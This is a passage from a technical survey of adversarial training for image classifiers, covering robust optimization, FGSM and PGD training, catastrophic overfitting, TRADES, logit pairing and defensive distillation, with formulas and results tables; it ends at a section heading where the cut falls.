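In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the allowed version of each image that gives the highest loss. In the outer minimization, the defender chooses parameters that keep the loss low on those versions.

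A low value of this objective would be a guarantee. With the cross-entropy loss, a value below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 means that the correct class has a probability above one half. If the inner maximum for an image is below 0.69, no perturbation in the set can change the network's answer. But the guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, which Shaham and colleagues call intractable in general. They replaced both problems with single steps and repeated the following procedure for each small batch of training images:

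1. Hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each image.
2. Move each image, in one step, to the point of its uncertainty set where the straight-line approximation of the loss is highest.
3. Update the parameters with one step of gradient descent on the moved images, using the original labels.

The network trains only on perturbed images, and step 2 recomputes the perturbations each round using the current parameters. Each round takes two forward and two backward passes instead of one of each, so training takes about twice as long.

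The choice of norm determines the direction of step 2. With an L-infinity set, every pixel moves by r according to the sign of its gradient, which is FGSM. With an L2 set, the image moves along the gradient itself. With an L1 set, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the best step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient in absolute value. In the earlier example, with a gradient of (3, −4) and r = 0.1, the L1 step is (0, −0.1). It raises the approximate loss by 0.4, compared with 0.7 for the L-infinity step and 0.5 for the L2 step. Shaham and colleagues found that changing a single pixel with an L1 step made a network misclassify some MNIST digits.

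A similar training method already existed. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained networks on the mixed loss

αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y),

with α = 0.5, so that the clean image and its FGSM version counted equally. Setting α to 0 gives the procedure of Shaham and colleagues with an L-infinity set. The min-max objective thus explains why the earlier method should work, and it allows for other sets and for better ways of finding the maximum.

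Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that training on altered images helps much less when the changes are random than when they are worst-case. An MNIST network trained on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM inputs, compared with 89.4% for ordinary training and 17.9% for training on the mixed loss. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely produce difficult training examples.

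### A linear case with an exact maximum

For logistic regression one can write the inner maximum down exactly. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the score be w · x + b. The margin is y times the score, which is positive when the answer is correct, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). The most an attacker can do with an L-infinity budget is to lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is

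ln(1 + e^(−(margin − ε‖w‖₁))).

Suppose the margin is 2 and ε‖w‖₁ is 1. The clean loss is ln(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.127, and the worst-case loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.313. A gradient penalty of matching strength would capture only part of this increase. The slope of the loss at a margin of 2 has magnitude of about 0.119, so the straight-line estimate of the worst-case loss is 0.127 + 0.119 = 0.246.

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles the lasso penalty, but it lies inside the loss instead of being added to it. At a margin of 10, the same attack raises the loss by less than 0.0001, so that example no longer pushes the weights to shrink. At a margin of −5, where the answer is already wrong, the loss rises by almost 1. An L1 penalty on the weights applies equally in both cases. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore considered such a penalty too pessimistic, especially in deep networks, where no single perturbation can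 do the maximum damage to every unit. Their MNIST networks trained well on FGSM inputs with ε = 0.25, but an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the training error above 5%.

The worst-case loss of logistic regression is also convex in the weights, so any local minimum is a global minimum. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses this convexity to analyse how training proceeds. In a deep network, the inner problem has many local maxima, the outer problem is not convex, and neither can be solved exactly in practice.

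### Stored inputs and one-step attacks

Shaham and colleagues tested their procedure on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained an ordinary convolutional network, attacked it with single steps in the three norms, and stored inputs that fooled it. This gave them 1,203 adversarial inputs for MNIST and 1,712 for CIFAR-10, all made from test images that the network had classified correctly. They then retrained the network with each type of uncertainty set.

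| Training | MNIST: clean | MNIST: stored adversarial inputs | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: stored adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| L1 set | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
| L2 set | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| L-infinity set | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

Clean accuracy rose slightly in every case, which suggests that the procedure also reduced overfitting. On MNIST, the largest gain was 24 more correct answers out of 10,000.

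The 79.96% accuracy on stored inputs is weaker evidence because it comes from a replay test. Shaham and colleagues selected inputs that fooled the ordinary network in the table, which is the only reason it scores 0%. A second ordinary network would probably have classified some of these inputs correctly, so the test does not show how much of the 79.96% is due to robust training.

Shaham and colleagues also made new FGSM inputs against each network, and the retrained networks did much better than the ordinary ones over a range of budgets. But FGSM takes the same kind of single step that the networks had trained on. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that one reported accuracy, 70% at ε = 0.7, could not be a true robust accuracy. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, so the single step must have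 missed most of the perturbations that would have worked.

### How one-step training fails

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied one-step adversarial training to ImageNet. They replaced half of each batch with perturbed images, which worked better on this dataset than replacing the whole batch. Their preferred attack was a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. Training on this attack at a budget of 16/255 raised accuracy under the same attack from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

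The trained network had an accuracy of 1.5% against an attack that took many small steps towards the least likely class, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. It did worse than the ordinary network against an attack that took many small steps away from the correct class, with an accuracy of 23.2% compared with 25.9%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on many-step attacks but saw no benefit, and they suspected that much larger networks might be necessary.

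Kurakin and colleagues also found that when they used plain FGSM for both training and testing, the network classified perturbed images more accurately than clean ones. It was right on 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images that FGSM had perturbed by 8/255. They called this effect label leaking. Their explanation was that FGSM computes its step from the correct label and always alters the image in the same simple way, so the network can learn to recognise the alteration and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label.

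This explanation may be incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reported label leaking even with attacks that did not use the correct labels. It suggested another cause, which is that after one-step training, a small step in the direction that should raise the loss can lower it.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, gave a more general account. A network can achieve a low loss on one-step perturbations in two ways. It can become robust, so that no perturbation in the set does much harm. Or its loss can curve so sharply around each image that a single gradient step leads to a harmless point, while harmful points remain nearby. The one-step loss does not distinguish between the two, because the network's parameters determine both how well it resists the attack and how strong the attack is.

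Several measurements on the ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues supported this account. The cosine similarity between the one-step and many-step perturbations was 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. The adversarially trained network also had larger gradients than the ordinary one, so its loss was not simply flat. Inputs made against an undefended network of another type fooled it 36.3% of the time, while the one-step attack on the network itself succeeded only 26.6% of the time. Testers look for transferred attacks that succeed more often than direct ones as a sign of gradient masking.

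Tramèr and colleagues then found a way around the masking that takes very little computation. Their attack first moves every pixel up or down at random by half the budget, then uses the other half for a gradient step from the new point. This raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two ordinary gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, which means that, near the original image, a random step was more useful than one based on the network's own gradient.

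To fix this, they took some of the training perturbations from other networks, whose parameters stay fixed. The network in training cannot weaken these perturbations by changing its own gradients. On ImageNet, the highest error rate under any of the black-box attacks they tried fell from 40.8% with ordinary one-step training to 33.4%. A network trained this way finished first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, where the attackers had no access to the defended networks. But white-box attacks with many steps, or with a random first step, succeeded about as often as before.

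### Training on many-step attacks

Mądry and colleagues kept the min-max objective but used more computation to approximate the inner maximum. For every batch, they ran PGD from a random point within the budget and updated the parameters using the resulting examples. They used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 on MNIST.

Training on PGD examples helps only if PGD gets close to the true maximum loss. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD around a few individual images, from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the set of allowed perturbations. But the losses at these maxima were nearly the same, with no outliers, suggesting that it hardly matters which one an attack finds. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would also be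 robust to any other attack that relies only on gradients. They acknowledged that a few maxima with much higher loss might exist where gradient methods are unlikely to find them.

The outer problem raises a further difficulty, because the most harmful perturbation changes whenever the parameters change. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted that training on FGSM inputs does not take this reaction into account. According to Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, it does not have to. Let δ* be the perturbation that maximizes the loss at the current parameters. If δ* is unique and the loss is smooth enough, then

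∇_θ ( max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ) = ∇_θ J(θ, x + δ*, y),

where the right-hand side treats δ* as a constant. One can therefore find the worst input, treat it as an ordinary training example, and still follow the correct gradient of the worst-case loss.

For example, suppose a linear classifier has a single positive weight w, the input is 2, the label is +1 and the perturbation budget is 0.5. The worst perturbation is −0.5, so the worst-case margin is 2w − 0.5w = 1.5w, and its derivative with respect to w is 1.5. Treating the perturbed input, 1.5, as fixed gives the same derivative. This agreement fails only at w = 0, where the worst perturbation jumps from −0.5 to +0.5 as w becomes negative.

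Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because ReLU units make the loss non-smooth at some points and PGD finds local maxima instead of the global one. Mądry and colleagues argued that training almost never lands exactly on one of those points. They also argued that a local maximum is the global maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so each update at least improves the network against an attacker confined to that set. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the inner solution is far from the global maximum.

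Another problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes an objection by Latorre and colleagues, who showed that a step based on only one of these perturbations can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose two perturbations cause the same loss, and increasing a certain parameter raises the loss at a rate of 1 for the first and lowers it at a rate of 2 for the second. An update based on the first perturbation decreases the parameter by, say, 0.1. This lowers the first loss by 0.1 but raises the second, and therefore the maximum, by 0.2. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the loss on PGD inputs nevertheless fell steadily throughout training.

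The size of the network also matters. A robust classifier must keep a whole box around each image on the correct side of the boundary between classes, which generally requires a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks on PGD inputs, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training worked well at that size. The table shows accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a standard residual network and one ten times as wide.

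| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | Standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on FGSM were more accurate on FGSM inputs than on clean images, another case of label leaking, and misclassified every PGD input. Testing with FGSM alone would have ranked them far above the networks trained on PGD. The extra width raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points but its accuracy under PGD by only 2.1 points.

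On MNIST, the PGD-trained network had an accuracy of 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which ran 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Its accuracy was 93.2% under the 40-step attack from one starting point. The stronger attack thus fooled the network on about 4% of the images it had classified correctly under the weaker one, so a single run of PGD does not always find a perturbation that works.

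MNIST is also an unusually easy case. Mądry and colleagues found that their network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which did little more than set pixels below some threshold to zero. This removes small changes to a blank background. Tramèr and colleagues obtained similar robustness on MNIST without adversarial training by rounding each pixel to black or white. No such shortcut exists for photographs, and Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

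They published both networks and invited other researchers to attack them. After stronger attacks had defeated many other defences, Wong, Rice and Kolter wrote in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that PGD training was still robust in practice. Their claim is about the method, and the exact accuracies remain upper limits. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a strong PGD attack may need thousands of steps for an accurate estimate, whereas the 45.8% figure came from an attack with 20. Scionis, Melis and colleagues add in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) that even AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the true worst case.

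### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on many-step attacks is slow because every step needs its own forward and backward pass. With seven steps per batch, training takes roughly eight times as long as usual. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), the first paper to apply PGD training to ImageNet, spread the work over 50 machines.

Wong and colleagues found that a single step could be enough if it started from a random point within the budget. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and tested them with a PGD attack of 50 steps from 10 starting points.

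| Training | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the image itself | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven steps (PGD) | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

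Wong and colleagues described the one-step method as equal to PGD training. Its accuracy under attack was about equal to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD training, but PGD training with the same modern speed-ups scored 4.6 percentage points higher than the one-step method.

Early stopping made a large difference for the network trained with attacks that started from the image itself, because that network had some real robustness partway through training and lost all of it later. Wong and colleagues called this loss catastrophic overfitting and thought it might explain why earlier attempts at one-step training had failed.

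They attributed the collapse to the network's overfitting to a narrow range of perturbations. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputed this, arguing that variety is not crucial and that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε. From a random starting point, a step of ε takes about half the pixels past the limit, and these are cut back to ε. The others end up changed by between 0 and ε. The typical L2 length is then about 82% of the FGSM length, and the straight-line approximation is more accurate over the shorter distance. A step of 2ε carries every pixel to the limit from any starting point, which fits the 0.00% for steps of 16/255. If this account is correct, a random start should stop working when ε itself is larger, and the paper's experiments showed that it does.

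Random starts can also fail when training runs longer. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that they only delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about the 20th pass through the data to about the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposed that random starts work for a different reason, which is that they let the network recover after a collapse has begun. To test this, the paper trained a network without random starts and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed several times but was robust at the end.

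*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) explains why the network does not recover by itself. Pan trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM inputs and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same 100 batches, the cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so from then on the network was in effect training on harmless perturbations.

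Pan also saved a running average of the weights, which changes more slowly, and this averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. He then moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, measuring the loss and robustness at each step. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost about three quarters of its robustness. Gradient descent responds only to changes in the training loss, so it does little to move the weights back toward the averaged ones.

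These measurements also offer a practical way to test whether one step solves the inner problem well enough. The agreement between the one-step and PGD directions began to fall 200 to 300 batches before robustness did, so someone who checks only once per pass through the data would not notice the decline in time. A weak many-step attack cannot replace this comparison because it can miss the collapse. When Pan tested the collapsing network with three PGD steps, its measured accuracy rose to 86%.

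Pan's remedy is to check accuracy under PGD after each pass through the data and reset the weights to their running average if it has dropped sharply. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none did with them. The networks trained with resets had 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. On CIFAR-100 they had 27.15%, slightly more than a network trained on a many-step attack, and training took about half the computation. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a similar 49.62% on CIFAR-10 for a method that adjusts the norm of the single step during training. The basic form of that method needs only 2% more computation than FGSM training.

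Both methods add a loss term that keeps the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images close together, so neither result comes from the min-max objective alone. Pan found that resetting the weights did not fix plain FGSM training, because without such a term the running average eventually drifts as well.

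## Keeping the output steady: objectives that compare clean and perturbed inputs

Robust optimization trains a network to give each perturbed image its correct label. A different aim is that the prediction should not move when the image barely changes, whether or not anyone knows the correct label. Training for this adds a term to the loss that compares the network's outputs on an image x and on a perturbed copy x′:

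J(θ, x, y) + β · D(f(x), f(x′)),

where D measures the difference between the outputs and β sets the weight of the term. Gradient penalties also aim for steady outputs, but they constrain the network only very close to x, while the copy can be as far away as the perturbation budget allows. The methods below differ in how they measure the difference and in how they choose the copy.

### Virtual adversarial training

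Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence for D. If the network gives the classes probabilities p₁, p₂, … on the clean image and q₁, q₂, … on the copy, the divergence is

KL(p‖q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. If a perturbation shifts the probabilities of two classes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25 ≈ 0.23. The network predicts the same class in both cases, but the objective still penalizes the shift. The formula does not use the correct label.

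The copy is x + r, where r is the perturbation of L2 length at most ε that makes the divergence largest. A gradient step from x cannot find it. At r = 0 the divergence is zero, which is its minimum, and the slope of a smooth function at its minimum is zero. Near x, the divergence therefore depends on its curvature:

KL ≈ ½ rᵀHr,

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives with respect to r. The best r points along the dominant eigenvector of H, the direction that H stretches most.

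Computing eigenvectors exactly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of pixels, so Miyato and colleagues used power iteration. This method starts from a random direction d of length 1, replaces d with Hd, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Each round stretches the part of d along the dominant eigenvector more than the rest. For example, if H multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, the direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.95, 0.32) after one round and (0.997, 0.08) after two.

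The method approximates Hd without computing H. The gradient of the divergence is zero at r = 0, so the gradient a short distance ξ along d is approximately ξHd, and rescaling removes the factor ξ. One round of power iteration was enough in the experiments, and computing the whole term takes at most three forward and three backward passes per update. The update treats the perturbation and the clean output as constants, so it moves the output on the perturbed copy towards the clean output.

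Miyato and colleagues tested the method mostly for accuracy on clean images when labels are scarce, because the comparison term can also use unlabelled images. With 100 labelled MNIST images and 58,900 unlabelled ones, the error rate was 2.33%, compared with 21.98% for an ordinary network. With 1,000 labels on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it fell from 43.21% to 24.63%. A longer paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), reported the best results of the time on SVHN and CIFAR-10 with few labels.

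The choice of perturbation direction affected even accuracy on clean inputs. Training with all the MNIST labels gave an error rate of 0.64% with the virtual adversarial direction, 0.84% with random directions and 1.11% without perturbations.

### Stability training

*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) addresses accidental changes to images, such as compression, resizing and cropping. In one example, a network gave "fox" a probability of 27% in one video frame and 63% in a neighbouring frame that looked the same. The method creates the perturbed copy of an image by adding random Gaussian noise to each pixel, so it doesn't need to search for a perturbation.

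A simpler approach is to add the noisy copies to the training set with their labels. Zheng and colleagues found that this made the network fit its task worse. When they trained a network to rank images by similarity, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 cut its score from 7,312 to 5,065. They therefore computed the original loss only on the clean image and used the noisy copy only in the comparison term. For classification, this term is the cross-entropy between the two outputs, which differs from the KL divergence by an amount that does not depend on the noisy copy.

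On ImageNet, stability training raised accuracy on heavily compressed images from 61.1% to 67.9% and left accuracy on the originals almost unchanged (77.9% against 77.8%). It also improved the detection of near-duplicate images. In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) found that stability training matched or beat training on distorted images for specific distortions, and that it helped more consistently with distortions absent from training.

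But an attacker does not choose perturbations at random. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network with this method. Its accuracy was 94.64% on clean inputs and 0.15% under a 20-step PGD attack.

### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) combined a comparison term with adversarial training. Adversarial training teaches a network that a perturbed photograph of a cat shows a cat, but not that it shows the same cat as the original photograph. Kannan and colleagues thought that this extra information would lead the network to rely on more meaningful features. Their objective is

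J_adv + λ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²,

where J_adv is the loss on a mixture of clean and PGD inputs and z(x) is the list of logits. Comparing logits is stricter than comparing probabilities, because adding 5 to every logit changes the pairing term but not the probabilities. The pairing term also falls if the network simply makes all its logits smaller. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that part of the method's effect comes from this.

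On ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attacks, compared with 3.9% for PGD training without the pairing term. Clean accuracy was 72%. The attacks were targeted and took at most ten steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They first raised the number of attack steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100, which reduced accuracy significantly. They then ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps. It made the network predict the target class 98.6% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

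Plots of the loss surface around test images showed that the pairing sometimes made it bumpier, so gradient descent needed more steps to reach an adversarial input. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the defence was not robust under the threat model its inventors had chosen. They also noted that it departed from the min-max objective in two ways. The training loss included clean images, and the training perturbations were chosen to produce a particular wrong class instead of the highest loss.

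Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that the figures in their paper came from other, unreleased networks. The 27.9% and 0.6% figures may therefore come from different networks. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) added in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the tested network had been trained with the classification loss on clean images only, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training.

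Mosbach and colleagues ran a broader test, which included two methods from the same paper that need less computation and no adversarial inputs. Clean logit pairing compares the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. The table gives accuracies under PGD with its usual settings and under the strongest PGD attack they tried, which used more and larger steps and between 100 and 10,000 random starts. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other datasets. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

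| Training | Dataset | Usual PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, released network | Tiny ImageNet | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, classification loss on clean images only | CIFAR-10 | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training on half of each batch | CIFAR-10 | 18.6% | 7.3% |

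The two methods that need little compute made the attack harder to run without making the network much more robust. Adversarial logit pairing, however, kept a small advantage over adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether this advantage came from real robustness or was another effect of a distorted loss surface.

### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues derived their comparison term from an analysis of the errors an attacker can cause. An attack succeeds on an image either because the network gets it wrong without any perturbation, or because the network gets it right but a point within the budget has a different answer. The robust error is therefore the sum of two parts:

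robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The two parts can conflict. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. A classifier that matches the stripes has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is also 50%.

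Neither error is differentiable, so training needs substitutes. For the natural error, Zhang and colleagues used an ordinary classification loss. For the boundary error, they first dropped the condition that the clean answer is correct. This leaves the share of images for which some allowed x′ gets a different answer from x, a quantity that depends only on the network's outputs. In a two-class problem, where the sign of a score f gives the answer, f(x)f(x′) is negative when the answer changes. A loss that is large for negative values of this product is an upper bound on the boundary error.

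The resulting method is called TRADES. Its objective, in the form that *SORA* (2026) gives for current use, is

min over θ of Σᵢ ( J(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + β · max over x′ᵢ of KL(f(xᵢ)‖f(x′ᵢ)) ).

Zhang and colleagues proved that no tighter bound of this kind can hold for all classifiers and data distributions. The bound can still be loose for a particular dataset. They called the extension to more than two classes a heuristic.

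The weight β controls the trade-off between the two errors. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased a small residual network's accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising β to 5 was much less favourable, adding 6.0 points of robust accuracy and lowering clean accuracy by another 5.3 points.

The next table separates boundary errors from the other errors of larger CIFAR-10 networks, using the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues measured under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The boundary error figures are lower bounds because a better attack might find more errors.

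| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | 4.7% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Stability training | 5.4% | 94.5% | 99.9% |
| PGD training | 12.7% | 40.3% | 53.0% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 11.4% | 39.5% | 50.9% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 15.1% | 28.3% | 43.4% |

With β = 6, the robust accuracy was 56.61%, compared with 47.04% for PGD training. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the attack from 20 steps to 1,000, the accuracy fell only to 56.43%. The method won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a black-box competition with about 2,000 submissions. Attackers needed perturbations 11.41% larger on average to fool the winning entry than the runner-up.

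TRADES can also use unlabelled images, because its comparison term needs no label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) does this by comparing the outputs on perturbed unlabelled images with an ordinarily trained network's predictions on the clean images.

### How the perturbed copy is found

The TRADES term is almost the same as the one in virtual adversarial training, and both methods search for a perturbation that maximizes the term, then train the model to reduce it. TRADES searches more thoroughly, with ten PGD steps where virtual adversarial training uses one round of power iteration. TRADES also has to start its search from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the gradient of the divergence is zero at the image itself.

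A comparison term encourages steady outputs only on the perturbed copies used in training. Stability training uses random copies and clean logit pairing uses none, so neither does much to keep the output steady in the direction that changes it most. Searching for that direction in a single step can lead to catastrophic overfitting, and adding a comparison term to the loss did not always prevent this in Pan's experiments.

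Adversarial logit pairing fits this pattern less well, because its training perturbations came from a many-step attack. But on ImageNet, that attack targeted one particular wrong class and could miss perturbations that more easily led to other wrong classes. Engstrom and colleagues suspected that this weakened the defence, and Mosbach and colleagues confirmed on Tiny ImageNet that adversarial training gave higher robust accuracy with an untargeted attack than with a targeted one.

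Recent work has kept the comparison term and changed the search or the weighting. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) searches for the perturbed copy of the input that maximizes the sum of the cross-entropy loss and the KL divergence. The cross-entropy term pushes the copy towards a wrong answer, while the KL term disturbs all the probabilities, to avoid perturbations that leave the ranking of the classes intact.

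*MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems design machine-learning methods, includes a similar variant written by the model Qwen 3.6 Plus. It finds the copy by maximizing the KL divergence and then minimizes

J(θ, x, y) + w · J(θ, x′, y) + 6w · KL,

where w is 1 minus the probability of the correct class on the copy. Images that the attack damages most therefore count most. Of the methods that five AI models designed, this one did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and worst on MNIST.

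TRADES remains a common baseline, though not always the most robust one. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), a small residual network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 had 82.98% clean accuracy and 52.35% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. Adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights gave 80.86% clean accuracy and 54.82% under attack. PGD may overstate the robustness of some of these networks, since *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES training can be unstable and its measured robustness can be too high.

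## Training on soft labels: defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains a network on clean images labelled with the probabilities that an earlier network of the same architecture gave them. It needs no perturbed copies, unlike comparison terms, which use a network's own probabilities on a clean image as the target for a perturbed copy.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* because they thought that ordinary labels make networks overconfident. An ordinary label is one-hot, meaning it gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Training on these labels pushes the network's predicted probability for the correct class towards 1, however ambiguous the image is.

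Papernot and colleagues give the example of a 7 written so badly that it looks like a 1. The one-hot label marks it only as a 7, while a trained network might give 7 a probability of 0.6 and 1 a probability of 0.4. A second network trained on these soft labels also learns that the two digits look alike. They expected such a network to fit individual images less tightly and to change its outputs more smoothly between them, which would leave attackers with smaller gradients.

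### Training at a high temperature

Distillation is an older technique, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced to transfer what a large network has learned to a smaller one. The large network's probabilities are usually almost one-hot, so distillation softens them by dividing the logits by a number T, the softmax temperature:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …),

where zᵢ is the logit of class i. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, and 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at T = 20. The ranking of the classes stays the same at every temperature.

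Defensive distillation keeps the size of the network unchanged and has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the one-hot labels at a high temperature, such as 20.
2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the same images, using the recorded probabilities as labels and the same temperature.
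4. Classify new images with the second network at a temperature of 1.

In theory, the second network should end up the same as the first, because its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the labels exactly. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged this but noted that real training only approximates the best solution. In their experiments, the second network resisted attacks better than the first.

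They justified the high temperature with a formula for the Jacobian. The response of the probability pᵢ to a pixel xⱼ is

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · pᵢ · Σₗ pₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ).

They concluded that, for fixed logits, raising T makes every entry of the Jacobian smaller. This is true when the logits are close together. With two classes and logits of 1 and 0, the first probability changes with the first logit at a rate of 0.197 at T = 1 and 0.025 at T = 10. But the probabilities in the formula also depend on T, and their change can make the entries larger. With logits of 10 and 0, the rate is 0.000045 at T = 1 and 0.020 at T = 10, more than 400 times higher.

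The temperature also returns to 1 in the last step, which removes the factor 1/T. Papernot and colleagues expected the lower sensitivity to remain in the weights, which do not change when the temperature does. They called this an intuition and left a formal analysis to later work.

### The original tests

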